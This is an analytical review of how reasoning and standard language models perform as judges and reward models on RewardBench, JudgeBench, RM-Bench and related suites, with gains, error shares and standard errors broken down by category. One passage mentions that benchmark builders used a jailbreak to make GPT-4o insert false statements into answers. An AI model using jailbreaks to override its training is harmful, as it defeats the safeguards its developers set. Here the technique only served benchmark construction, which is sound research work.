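# Reasoning and Standard Models as Judges, Compared by Benchmark Category

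## What the benchmarks measure and how a gain is counted

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using one large language model to grade another's output. The grading model, or judge, receives a prompt and two or more answers and decides which answer is best; in some set-ups it scores a single answer instead. Developers adopted judges because human grading is slow and expensive. According to *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), judges now rank competing models, provide the reward when developers train new ones, and choose among candidate answers when a model is in use.

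Researchers use benchmarks, collections of items where the better answer is already recorded, to measure how often judges are wrong. Some judges are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before giving a verdict. This is commonly thought to help with math, code and logic but do little for conversation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found roughly that pattern, with clear gains in math and coding and small or even negative ones on simpler material. But a category called "chat" or "reasoning" can contain quite different items in different benchmarks, and the same improvement can look large or negligible depending on how one counts it.

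### A judge, a reward model and one test item

A reward model does a similar job with a number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. People compare pairs of answers, and developers then copy a language model and train it on those choices until it outputs a score r for any prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a prediction:

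P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. During training, an algorithm adjusts another model so that its answers score higher. A scalar reward model writes no text, while a generative reward model writes some before its score or verdict and so differs from a judge mainly in what people use it for. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes reasoning reward models, whose text is a long, connected argument.

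*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a math item that asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct answer, called the "chosen" one, notes that all the angles are below 90° and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The three wrong answers, called "rejected", all say it is obtuse, so siding with the majority would fail here. Two of them even state that 80° is more than 90°. A reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if the chosen answer scores highest. A judge can instead compare all four answers and name the best. A standard judge gives its choice at once or after a short explanation, whereas a reasoning judge would typically work out the type of triangle before returning to the answers. For both kinds of judge, only the verdict counts, and accuracy is the share of items with a correct verdict.

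Most suites use pairs of answers, and the scores within a pair can be very close. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an item about Schrödinger's cat in which the correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer only replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Another makes the same mistake and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and the long wrong answer 4.66. The formula converts these scores into a 50.2% chance that the correct answer beats the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance that it beats the long one. The reward model therefore gets the first comparison right and the second wrong, an error Liu and colleagues attribute to the length of the wrong answer.

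### Six suites and the source of their labels

Two more suites matter for reasoning judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which tests whether a judge notices that a polished answer has ignored the instruction. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines votes from ordinary users with questions that have a known answer.

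| Suite | Categories and number of items | Format | Chance level | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat 358, hard chat 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431 | Pair | 50% | Chat: stronger against weaker model, or high against low GPT-4 rating, plus a check by hand. Hard chat: almost all from LLMBar. Safety: whether the answer ought to refuse. Reasoning: correct against faulty code or math |
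| LLMBar | Natural 100, adversarial 319 | Pair | 50% | Adherence to the instruction, with many planted departures; the authors checked every item |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge 154, reasoning 98, math 56, coding 42 | Pair, in both orders | 25% for a judge that guesses afresh each time; 50% for a reward model | Known answers and code tests |
| RM-Bench | Chat 129, safety 441, math 529, code 228 | Pair, each answer in three styles | 50% | Chat: planted factual errors. Math and code: known answers and tests. Safety: whether the answer ought to refuse |
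| RewardBench 2 | Factuality 475, precise instruction following 160, math 183, safety 450, focus 495, ties 102 | One right answer among four, except in ties | 25%, except in ties | Factuality: agreement of two models. Instructions: a checking program. Math: majority vote and hand check. Safety: rubrics and hand check. Focus: planted off-topic answers. Ties: known answers |
| PPE | Human preference 16,038 pairs; correctness 2,555 prompts on knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following | Pair | 50% | User votes; known answers and automatic checks |

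Chen and colleagues swap RewardBench's reasoning and safety counts, listing 740 reasoning pairs and 1,431 safety pairs. The reasoning count should be 1,431, because Lambert and colleagues list 447 math pairs and 164 pairs in each of six programming languages. More than two thirds of the reasoning pairs therefore involve finding bugs in code. For RM-Bench's chat category, Liu and colleagues give 129 items in their table of counts but 183 in the text. Chen and colleagues also use 129.

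The suites also overlap. All 419 LLMBar pairs reappear in RewardBench's hard chat category, where they make up 92% of the pairs, so a judge that does well on both has done well on mostly the same pairs. Despite its name, hard chat largely tests whether an answer does what the prompt asked.

RM-Bench and the ties category have their own scoring rules. In RM-Bench, the right and wrong answers to each prompt both come in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues call a comparison hard when the wrong answer has the more attractive style and easy when the right one does. A ties prompt, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, has several right answers. Malik and colleagues check that every right answer scores above every wrong one and that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread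 among the right ones.

In a checkable item, a fact, a proof, a test or an explicit constraint determines which answer is better. In a preference item, the label records which answer somebody liked better. Almost all the items in the table are meant to be checkable, and the clear exception is the user votes in PPE. RewardBench's chat pairs fall in between, because their labels rest either on GPT-4's own ratings or on one model being stronger than another, for example GPT-4 Turbo against the much weaker Alpaca 7B. Liu and colleagues object that a reward model can get such items right by recognising the style of a strong model. In RewardBench 2's factuality category, two language models label which answers are accurate, so a judge's score there partly measures its agreement with those models.

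Labels are most reliable when questions have known answers. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same hard question several times and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, so style would reveal little about which was correct. They also dropped answers that an automatic checker and a second model graded differently, because the cause was usually a formatting fault that judges could have used as a shortcut. Other benchmark builders planted errors, which let them choose the difficulty. For RM-Bench's chat items, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that overrides a model's training, to make GPT-4o add false statements to good answers. For part of LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues paired a fluent answer to a similar but different instruction with a plainer answer to the right one. Frick and colleagues argue that manufactured mistakes differ from those a reward model encounters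 in real training, so PPE includes only errors that models made without being told to.

People often disagree about which answer they prefer. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement between annotators of 66% and 63% on two earlier preference sets, compared with 94% between experts on LLMBar. Tan and colleagues add that on hard questions voters are misled by longer or more plausible answers, and they argue that style should decide between two answers only when both are correct and follow the instruction. Votes have the advantage of reflecting actual use, and the 16,038 votes in PPE come from 6,120 people, so individual quirks average out when whole models are ranked. Single votes are still hard to predict, which keeps the highest achievable accuracy on preference items well below 100%. Headroom, the gap between a judge's accuracy and 100%, therefore overstates how much better judging could raise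 accuracy on these items.

### Why judges see each pair in both orders

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, which is called position bias. A reward model that scores answers one at a time does not have this bias. Zeng and colleagues report each judge's accuracy and its positional agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer in both orders. Guessing gives 50% on both measures. When they asked GPT-4 for only a verdict, its positional agreement was 97% on the natural pairs and 89% on the adversarial ones.

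A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% on a benchmark that always puts the chosen answer first. Frick and colleagues randomise the positions, which lowers that judge's score to about 50%. Tan and colleagues are stricter and run every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two verdicts favour different answers, the pair counts as wrong, so the always-first judge scores zero. Two ties also count as wrong, while one right verdict and one tie count as right.

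A judge that flips a coin in each run scores 25%, because it has to be right in both runs. Tan and colleagues nonetheless compare their judges with a random baseline of 50%. That baseline is correct for reward models, but a judge that scores 40% under the two-run rule may be doing better than guessing.

### Same-model and cross-model comparisons

Developers usually make a reasoning model by training it on problems with checkable answers until it writes out long working before answering. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this training aims at solving problems and rarely at judging, so it is an open question whether the skill carries over. In most of their tests, Tan and colleagues prompt every model, including the standard ones, to answer the question itself before comparing the candidate answers. The standard judge's score may therefore already include some of the benefit of working through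 the problem.

A cross-model comparison sets a reasoning model against a different standard model. The two may also differ in size, training data and age, and nobody can tell from the scores how much each difference contributed. The test items can also bias the result. JudgeBench pairs come from GPT-4o's own answers to questions it sometimes gets wrong, which makes them especially hard for GPT-4o to judge. When a reasoning model beats GPT-4o there, part of its lead comes from that disadvantage. The RM-R1 judges differ in another way, because Chen and colleagues also trained them on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

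Some recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, so the same model can be tested with and without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, in both modes on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Because size and architecture stay fixed, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy primarily to reasoning. The control is imperfect, since developers may have put more effort into one mode than the other. The models tested are also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Even so, a five-point gain within the same model is better evidence about reasoning than a fifteen-point gain between different models.

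### Points, errors and noise

The simplest measure of gain is the reasoning judge's accuracy minus the standard judge's, in percentage points. If the standard judge is 70% accurate and the reasoning judge is 85% accurate, the gain is 15 points.

The share of errors removed relates the gain to what there was to fix. With E0 for the standard judge's error rate and E1 for the reasoning judge's, it is

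(E0 − E1) / E0

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 85% cuts errors by half, from 30% to 15%. A rise from 96% to 98% also cuts errors by half, though the gain is only 2 points. The share of errors removed is negative when the reasoning judge makes more mistakes than the standard one.

The share of errors removed is also easier to compare between suites with different chance levels. Suppose a judge settles 40% of items correctly and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 70% on ordinary pairs, but 55% with four answers or under JudgeBench's two-run rule. If reasoning raises the settled portion to 60%, accuracy rises by 10 points to 80% on pairs and by 15 points to 70% in the other formats, but the share of errors removed is one third in both cases. The match is only rough for real judges, which do not simply either know the answer or guess. The format of a benchmark can also vary between experiments.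 Zhang and colleagues describe all their items, including those from RewardBench 2, as a prompt with two answers, which would put chance on RewardBench 2 items at 50% instead of 25%.

The standard error indicates how far an accuracy might move if the benchmark had drawn a different set of similar items. For accuracy p, written as a fraction, on n items it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 chat pairs and 1,000 math pairs. Switching on a judge's thinking mode raises its correct verdicts from 96 to 98 in chat and from 700 to 850 in math, which halves the errors in both categories. The math gain is 15 points, against a standard error of 1.4 points for the starting accuracy. The chat gain is 2 points, equal to the standard error there, so a reader would reasonably call the result flat. But even a perfect judge could have gained only 4 points in chat. Two corrected verdicts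 out of a hundred could also easily be luck, so a flat result in such a small category is weak evidence for or against a benefit from reasoning.

RewardBench's chat category has little room left to show a gain. Chen and colleagues list GPT-4o at 96.1%, which leaves about 14 wrong verdicts out of 358, and any mistaken labels among those 14 reduce the room further. JudgeBench has plenty of room for improvement but very few items. A score of 60% on its 42 coding pairs has a standard error of 7.6 points, and a single pair changes the score by 2.4 points.

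The formula assumes independent items of equal weight, but some suites don't meet that assumption. RewardBench weights math and code equally in its reasoning score, although code has more than twice as many pairs. At 90% accuracy in both, this raises the standard error from 0.8 to 0.9 points, which hardly matters. The problem is more serious in RM-Bench, where the nine comparisons for each prompt share the same facts and the same error, so it is safer to use the number of prompts as n.

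A gain is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own noise. For judges tested on separate items, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A same-model comparison uses the same items twice, so its noise depends on how many verdicts change. If b verdicts go from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. In the invented chat category, two corrections with no new mistakes give a standard error of 1.4 points, and three corrections with one new mistake give a standard error of 2 points. A table of category averages does not contain b and c, so readers have to use the formula for separate items, which usually overstates the noise when two modes of one model agree on most verdicts.

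## RewardBench with thinking switched on and off

RewardBench covers chat as well as math and code, so it can test the common view that reasoning helps with math and code but does little for chat. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) ran it on three small Qwen3 models (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters), each with thinking mode off and on. The judge read the user's request and two answers and named the better one. The prompt was the same in both modes, and only a software setting determined whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. The recommended sampling settings also differ between the modes, but this difference is small compared with those in a cross-model comparison.

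RewardBench normally puts the two answers in a random order. Jayarao and colleagues instead ran every pair in both orders and calculated accuracy as the share of all verdicts that were correct, so guessing scores 50%. They also presented the study at the NeurIPS conference as *How Far Can SLMs Go Without 'Thinking' in the LLM-as-a-Judge Paradigm?*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

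### Results at three sizes

The standard errors below are for the gains. They use the formula for separate items, with each pair counted once because both orders contain the same answers.

| Model | Category | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Chat | 63.97 | 83.03 | 19.1 | 3.2 | 53% |
| 0.6B | Hard chat | 44.52 | 46.60 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4% |
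| 0.6B | Safety | 47.77 | 48.11 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 0.6B | Reasoning | 51.53 | 70.32 | 18.8 | 1.8 | 39% |
| 1.7B | Chat | 86.45 | 93.02 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 48% |
| 1.7B | Hard chat | 46.60 | 60.14 | 13.5 | 3.3 | 25% |
| 1.7B | Safety | 71.59 | 71.69 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0% |
| 1.7B | Reasoning | 65.79 | 86.92 | 21.1 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 4B | Chat | 95.11 | 96.09 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 4B | Hard chat | 60.09 | 78.78 | 18.7 | 3.0 | 47% |
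| 4B | Safety | 84.19 | 87.70 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 4B | Reasoning | 77.06 | 96.08 | 19.0 | 1.2 | 83% |

For the 4B model, thinking cuts the share of wrong chat verdicts from 4.89% to 3.91%. That removes 20% of the errors, but the gain of 0.98 points is smaller than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. In reasoning, wrong verdicts fall from 22.94% to 3.92%, which removes 83% of the errors. Hard chat accuracy rises by almost as many points as reasoning accuracy, but this removes only 47% of the errors because the error rate started much higher. Even with thinking on, the 4B judge gets more than a fifth of the hard chat verdicts wrong.

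Jayarao and colleagues also report how many verdicts changed in each direction. In chat, thinking mode alone was right in 2.66% of cases and non-thinking mode alone in 1.82%, or 19 and 13 of 716 verdicts. The paired formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points, still larger than the gain. In safety, the two shares are 6.15% and 2.70%, and the paired standard error is again 1.1 points, about a third of the gain. The 4B safety gain is therefore probably real, although the larger standard error in the table leaves it in doubt.

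Jayarao and colleagues write that hard chat consistently shows the largest gap between the modes. In their accuracy table, however, the gap is larger for reasoning at every size. The difference is narrow at 4B, but at 0.6B the gap is 18.8 points for reasoning and 2.1 for hard chat. The breakdown of changed verdicts implies that the 4B judge scored 81.57% in reasoning without thinking, rather than the table's 77.06%. That would reduce the reasoning gain to 14.9 points and make hard chat the category with the largest gap at that size.

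Weighting could explain the mismatch. RewardBench's official reasoning score weights math and code equally, whereas a plain count of verdicts gives code more weight. If that is the cause, the two averages imply that thinking raised the 4B judge's accuracy from about 65% to 95% on math and from about 89% to 97% on code, so most of the gain would come from math. With either weighting, thinking removes more than 80% of the errors in the reasoning category.

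Thinking has no clear benefit on chat for the 4B model, mainly because the chat pairs are easy and the model gets almost all of them right without it. The smaller models do improve. The 1.7B model gains 6.6 points on chat, and the 0.6B model gains 19.1, more than it gains in any other category. Without thinking, these two models score 86% and 64%, so they have far more chat mistakes to correct.

Room to improve is not enough for thinking to help. The 0.6B model gets about half of the hard chat and safety verdicts wrong in both modes, and Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum of ability before it can judge such pairs at all. The 0.6B model also makes more formatting errors with thinking on. It failed to give its verdict in the required form in 7% of hard chat cases and 14% of reasoning cases, compared with 4% and 7% with thinking off. If these failures count as wrong,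 the table understates the benefit of thinking in the reasoning category, where the gain among readable verdicts would be about 26 points instead of 19. The two larger models rarely made this mistake.

### What hard chat contains

Nearly all hard chat pairs come from LLMBar, so the category mainly tests instruction following. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate grading instructions for each group of pairs that list the faults a judge has to catch. In one group, the wrong answer solves a task that only resembles the one requested. In another, it is eloquent but incorrect. A third contains traps that people devised by hand.

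An item can look like chat and still be checkable. Suppose a user asks for three questions to put to a job candidate. One answer gives well-written advice on running an interview, and the other lists three questions. A judge that goes by overall impression may prefer the advice, while a judge that first works out what the user asked for and then checks each answer against it should choose the list.

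If "chat" means everyday requests in plain language, the 18.7-point gain at 4B therefore contradicts the claim that reasoning does little for chat, but not a narrower claim about preference items, because hard chat contains very few of them.

The effect of answer order fits this explanation. On a sample of 1,000 RewardBench pairs, Jayarao and colleagues measured how often the 4B judge picked the same answer in both orders. When the choice changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is wrong, so each inconsistent pair contributes half an error. In hard chat, thinking raised consistency from 72.8% to 80.0%, which accounts for only about 3.6 points of the gain. The other 15 points or so come from pairs where the non-thinking judge chose the wrong answer in both orders. LLMBar's polished wrong answers are meant to cause this kind of error.

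On reasoning pairs, by contrast, thinking raised consistency from 76.4% to 96.4%, which accounts for about 10 points, or at least half, of the gain. Without thinking, the 4B judge often changed its verdict on which solution was correct when the order of the answers changed.

The pattern also holds outside English. Jayarao and colleagues ran the 4B judge on a fifth of M-RewardBench, which is RewardBench translated into 23 languages. On average, thinking raised reasoning accuracy from 73.3% to 93.6%, hard chat from 56.5% to 67.3% and safety from 78.6% to 83.0%, while chat stayed at about 94%. Reasoning and hard chat improved in every language. Chat accuracy fell in 12 languages, rose in 10 and stayed the same in one, roughly as chance would produce. Because the questions are translations, these results are good evidence that the effect holds across languages but add little about other kinds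 of question.

### Examples, references and rubrics instead of thinking

Perhaps a non-thinking judge only lacks guidance, and a better prompt would do as much for it as thinking. Jayarao and colleagues tried four kinds of help with thinking off. They put worked examples in the prompt, which are other pairs with the correct verdict attached. They supplied a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic. They added a rubric, a short list of criteria for the type of pair at hand. Finally, they had the judge give several verdicts and combined them. The 4B accuracies, in percent, were:

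| Help given to the 4B judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.09 | 61.73 | 84.46 | 77.77 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.27 | 69.41 | 91.69 | 79.15 |
| Reference answer | 95.11 | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 |
| Rubric | 93.16 | 68.86 | 95.34 | 78.52 |
| Thinking, no other help | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 |

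Combining several verdicts adds less than two points in any category, so random errors were not the main problem. Examples, references and rubrics each add about nine or ten points in hard chat, roughly half of what thinking adds. In reasoning, only the reference answer makes a large difference, presumably because it often contains a correct solution that the judge can compare with the two candidates. Thinking adds more than twice as much as the reference answer and doesn't need a stronger model to write a solution. It also takes much less compute than seven worked examples, which make the prompt very long.

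Safety is the exception, because a rubric helps more than thinking does. The 4B judge scores 95.3% with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking. The 1.7B judge scores 84.5% with a rubric and 71.7% with thinking, which is no better than its score without either. Jayarao and colleagues explain that whether an answer ought to refuse depends on a chosen policy, which the rubric spells out. A judge cannot work out where a benchmark's authors drew the line between caution and excessive refusal by thinking longer, as it can with the angles of a triangle.

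The rubrics' lead over thinking is probably inflated, because the rubrics contain much of the answer. In those for dangerous requests, the stated correct response is to refuse, and in the one for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, it is to help. In practice, a judge would not be told which kind of request it was judging, and distinguishing the two is a large part of what the safety category tests.

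Worked examples are a fairer test, since they show the benchmark's standard without classifying the request being judged. With seven examples, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B judges score 58.0%, 79.8% and 91.7% on safety, also beating their scores with thinking of 48.1%, 71.7% and 87.7%. Information about the standard seems to matter more here than reasoning, but by a smaller margin than the rubric results suggest.

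The smallest model is an exception to Jayarao and colleagues' claim that rubrics do better on safety across model sizes. The rubric lowers its safety accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, below its score with thinking. The experiments also don't show whether developers should choose a rubric over thinking, because a judge can use both, and the comparison covers rubrics only with thinking off.

### Larger models in related pairs

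All three Qwen3 judges are small by current standards. In *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested larger judges, using four pairs of openly available models. Each pair has a standard model and a reasoning model of the same size, from the same base model or series. This design falls between a same-model and a cross-model comparison, because developers trained the two models differently after their shared starting point, in ways that may affect more than the length of their reasoning.

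| Standard judge | Reasoning judge | Standard (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 89.74 | 91.18 | 1.4 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 89.31 | 91.05 | 1.7 | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 89.88 | 92.01 | 2.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 88.96 | 92.90 | 3.9 | 36% |

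These are overall RewardBench scores, and they appear to count every pair equally, so the reasoning category makes up nearly half of the total. Scored the same way, Qwen3 4B rises from roughly 80% to 91% with thinking on. The larger judges score almost as high without reasoning as Qwen3 4B does with it, so they have much less room to improve. That does not fully explain their smaller gains, because reasoning removes only 14% to 36% of their errors, compared with more than half of Qwen3 4B's.

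Across RewardBench and JudgeBench, Huang and colleagues find the clearest improvements in code and math. The RewardBench category scores for the DeepSeek pair are more mixed. The reasoning judge, DeepSeek-R1, scores higher than DeepSeek-V3 in chat (95.5% against 90.5%), reasoning (94.8% against 92.7%) and safety (87.7% against 86.4%), but lower in hard chat (81.6% against 85.1%). This is almost the reverse of the Qwen3 4B result, where chat was flat and hard chat improved greatly.

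The 5-point gain in chat has a standard error of 1.9 and is probably real. The 3.5-point drop in hard chat has a standard error of 2.5 and may be noise, especially since DeepSeek-R1 beats DeepSeek-V3 when Huang and colleagues test them on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. No gain here comes close to the 18.7 points at 4B. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3 already gets 85% of the hard chat pairs right without long reasoning, whereas the 4B judge got only 60%.

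The 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair fits the earlier pattern better, with chat rising from 96.4% to 98.0% and hard chat from 76.1% to 80.8%. The pair's reasoning and safety scores are hard to use. QwQ-32B's published category scores come close to its overall score only if its reasoning and safety scores were swapped. Those for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct don't match its overall score with or without a swap, so its chat scores also deserve some caution.

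Huang and colleagues also tried PlanJudge, a prompting method meant to reduce bias by having the judge follow an evaluation plan. When they gave the judge a ready-made plan for each RewardBench category, none of the four models they tested scored higher overall. When the judge wrote a plan that combined such guidance with its own analysis of the request, all four improved, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. DeepSeek-V3 gained the most and reached 93.1%, two points above DeepSeek-R1 without a plan. A standard judge can apparently get some of the benefit of reasoning by writing something useful before its verdict.

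### Reward models that wrote critiques in 2024

Several groups had already tested that idea on reward models in 2024, using short written critiques instead of long reasoning. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a separate language model critique each answer, then trained a reward model to score the answer and critique together. With critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, a reward model built on a 35-billion-parameter base model from Cohere improved from 69.3% to 79.6% in hard chat and from 71.8% to 85.3% in reasoning.

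Those gains are hard to attribute to reasoning itself, because GPT-4 Turbo's comments may have supplied information that the reward model lacked. When Ye and colleagues started from a version of the Cohere model with further training, the same comments still helped in hard chat but lowered reasoning accuracy from 90.3% to 87.1%. None of their Cohere-based reward models reached 40% in chat, well below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that the models had learned to prefer something that RewardBench counts as worse.

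Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained the reward model to write the critique itself. It first imitated critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and then learned to score answers using its own critiques. Its average RewardBench accuracy was higher than that of standard reward models built on the same Llama 3 models, by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. Accuracy improved in all four categories, including chat. The standard models had learned from the larger model's choices between answers but not from its critiques, so part of the gain may again come from extra teaching by the larger model.

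Ankner and colleagues then had the model write up to 16 critiques of each answer and averaged the scores. A single critique had helped in every category, but the additional ones helped only in reasoning, and by at most 0.7 points. Even there, the 8-billion-parameter model gained consistently only on answers of one or two sentences. On longer solutions, accuracy began to fall after eight critiques.

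*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Critic-RM, a method that doesn't use a larger teacher model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes critiques of the training answers, and the method keeps those whose scores agree with the human preference. It then trains the same model on the remaining critiques. A standard reward model with the same starting point and preference data scored 98.3% in chat, 74.5% in hard chat, 88.0% in reasoning and 83.8% in safety. The better version of Critic-RM scored 97.5%, 79.6%, 90.6% and 94.1% in the same categories.

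Chat scores were near the maximum and barely changed, while hard chat scores rose by five points, much as with Qwen3 a year later. The biggest change was in safety, where Critic-RM removed 64% of the errors, whereas thinking removed at most 22% of any Qwen3 judge's errors. Yu and colleagues also retrained the Critique-out-Loud design on their own data. It gained 5.2 points in safety and about one point or less elsewhere, so the improvement in all four categories did not recur.

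Training is the most likely reason that safety scores changed so much. Critic-RM learned from labelled safety pairs, and the filter kept critiques that matched those labels, so its written reasoning reflected criteria like the benchmark's. A Qwen3 judge in thinking mode had to infer those criteria. Critiques also made the criteria easier to learn. With a tenth of the training data, the standard reward model scored 73.6% on safety, while both versions of Critic-RM scored at least 90%.

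## JudgeBench and other tests of objectively correct answers

The larger judges made few mistakes on RewardBench's math and code pairs. Tan and colleagues note that the strongest model had reached 97%, and they suspect that many models had trained on some of the same data. They built JudgeBench to be much harder while still basing its labels on known answers.

### Turning hard questions into pairs

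The questions come from existing tests that have an answer key or an automatic check. The knowledge category uses MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten answer options each, in 14 subjects including physics, chemistry and law. The math category uses competition problems, and the coding category uses problems from programming contests. The category that Tan and colleagues call "reasoning" consists largely of logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, so "logic" is a clearer name.

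Tan and colleagues paired a right and a wrong answer from GPT-4o to each question, so they kept only questions that GPT-4o got sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They argue that a model this inconsistent on a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Taking both answers from one model also keeps a judge's preference for its own writing from favouring either answer.

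GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it gave only a verdict and 56.6% when it first wrote its own answer to the question. Guessing gives only 25% under Tan and colleagues' two-run rule, so these scores are well above chance, though still poor for such a capable model. Tan and colleagues describe them as barely better than guessing. If GPT-4o judged some pairs correctly without guessing and guessed on the rest, it judged about 34% of pairs without guessing in the first case and 42% in the second.

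To test how much judging its own answers put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o's pairs, Claude scored 64.3% and GPT-4o 56.6%. The ranking reversed on Claude's pairs, where GPT-4o scored 53.9% and Claude 44.8%.

More generally, judging an answer to a hard problem is much like solving the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions, close to its accuracy as a judge, and three other models also had similar overall scores on both tasks. But in math, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly, while in coding it solved 74% and judged only 60% correctly. The other three models showed the same pattern. Code may have been harder to judge than to write because a faulty program can look fine until someone traces what it does with an awkward input.

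### The first reasoning judges

If judging an answer depends on solving the problem, models that reason at length should do well on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues tested several early reasoning models with the same answer-first prompt. The scores below, in percent, are now mainly of historical interest.

| Judge | Knowledge | Logic | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
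| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not write the response pairs, so it is a fairer standard judge than GPT-4o to compare the reasoning models with. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini beat Claude by 36 points in coding, 23 in logic and 21 in math, but by only 5 in knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly behind Claude in knowledge. These results fit the common view that reasoning helps with math, code and logic, but they compare different models, so other differences between the models could also contribute to the gaps.

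The three o3-mini rows come closer to a same-model comparison, but o3-mini reasons at every effort level, so they compare more reasoning with less. Going from low to high effort corrected a net 20 of the 98 logic pairs and 7 of the 42 coding pairs, gains of 20 and 17 percentage points with standard errors of about 6. The net gain was 7 of 154 pairs in knowledge and 2 of 56 in math, both within one standard error of zero. At low effort, math had only nine wrong verdicts to correct, but knowledge had 57, so a shortage of errors cannot explain the small gain in knowledge.

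Scalar reward models did especially poorly on code. Tan and colleagues tested five, and four of them scored exactly 50% on the coding pairs, no better than guessing, while the fifth scored 55%. The same five scored between 64% and 84% on math.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the knowledge questions

Huang and colleagues ran their four pairs of related models on JudgeBench as well as RewardBench. Four of the eight JudgeBench scores are exact fractions of 620, so the scores seem to cover both sets of JudgeBench pairs, 350 from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude. The standard errors below assume 620 pairs.

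| Standard judge | Reasoning judge | Standard (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 60.40 | 79.75 | 19.4 | 2.5 | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 74.00 | 83.87 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 79.45 | 82.42 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 14% |
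| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.19 | 80.48 | −3.7 | 2.2 | −23% |

The gain shrinks as the standard judge gets better, and in the DeepSeek pair the reasoning judge does worse than the standard one. Huang and colleagues trace that loss to the knowledge questions and blame R1's "zero" training (reinforcement learning without a prior stage of worked examples), which they say leads a model to make more false statements when answering factual questions.

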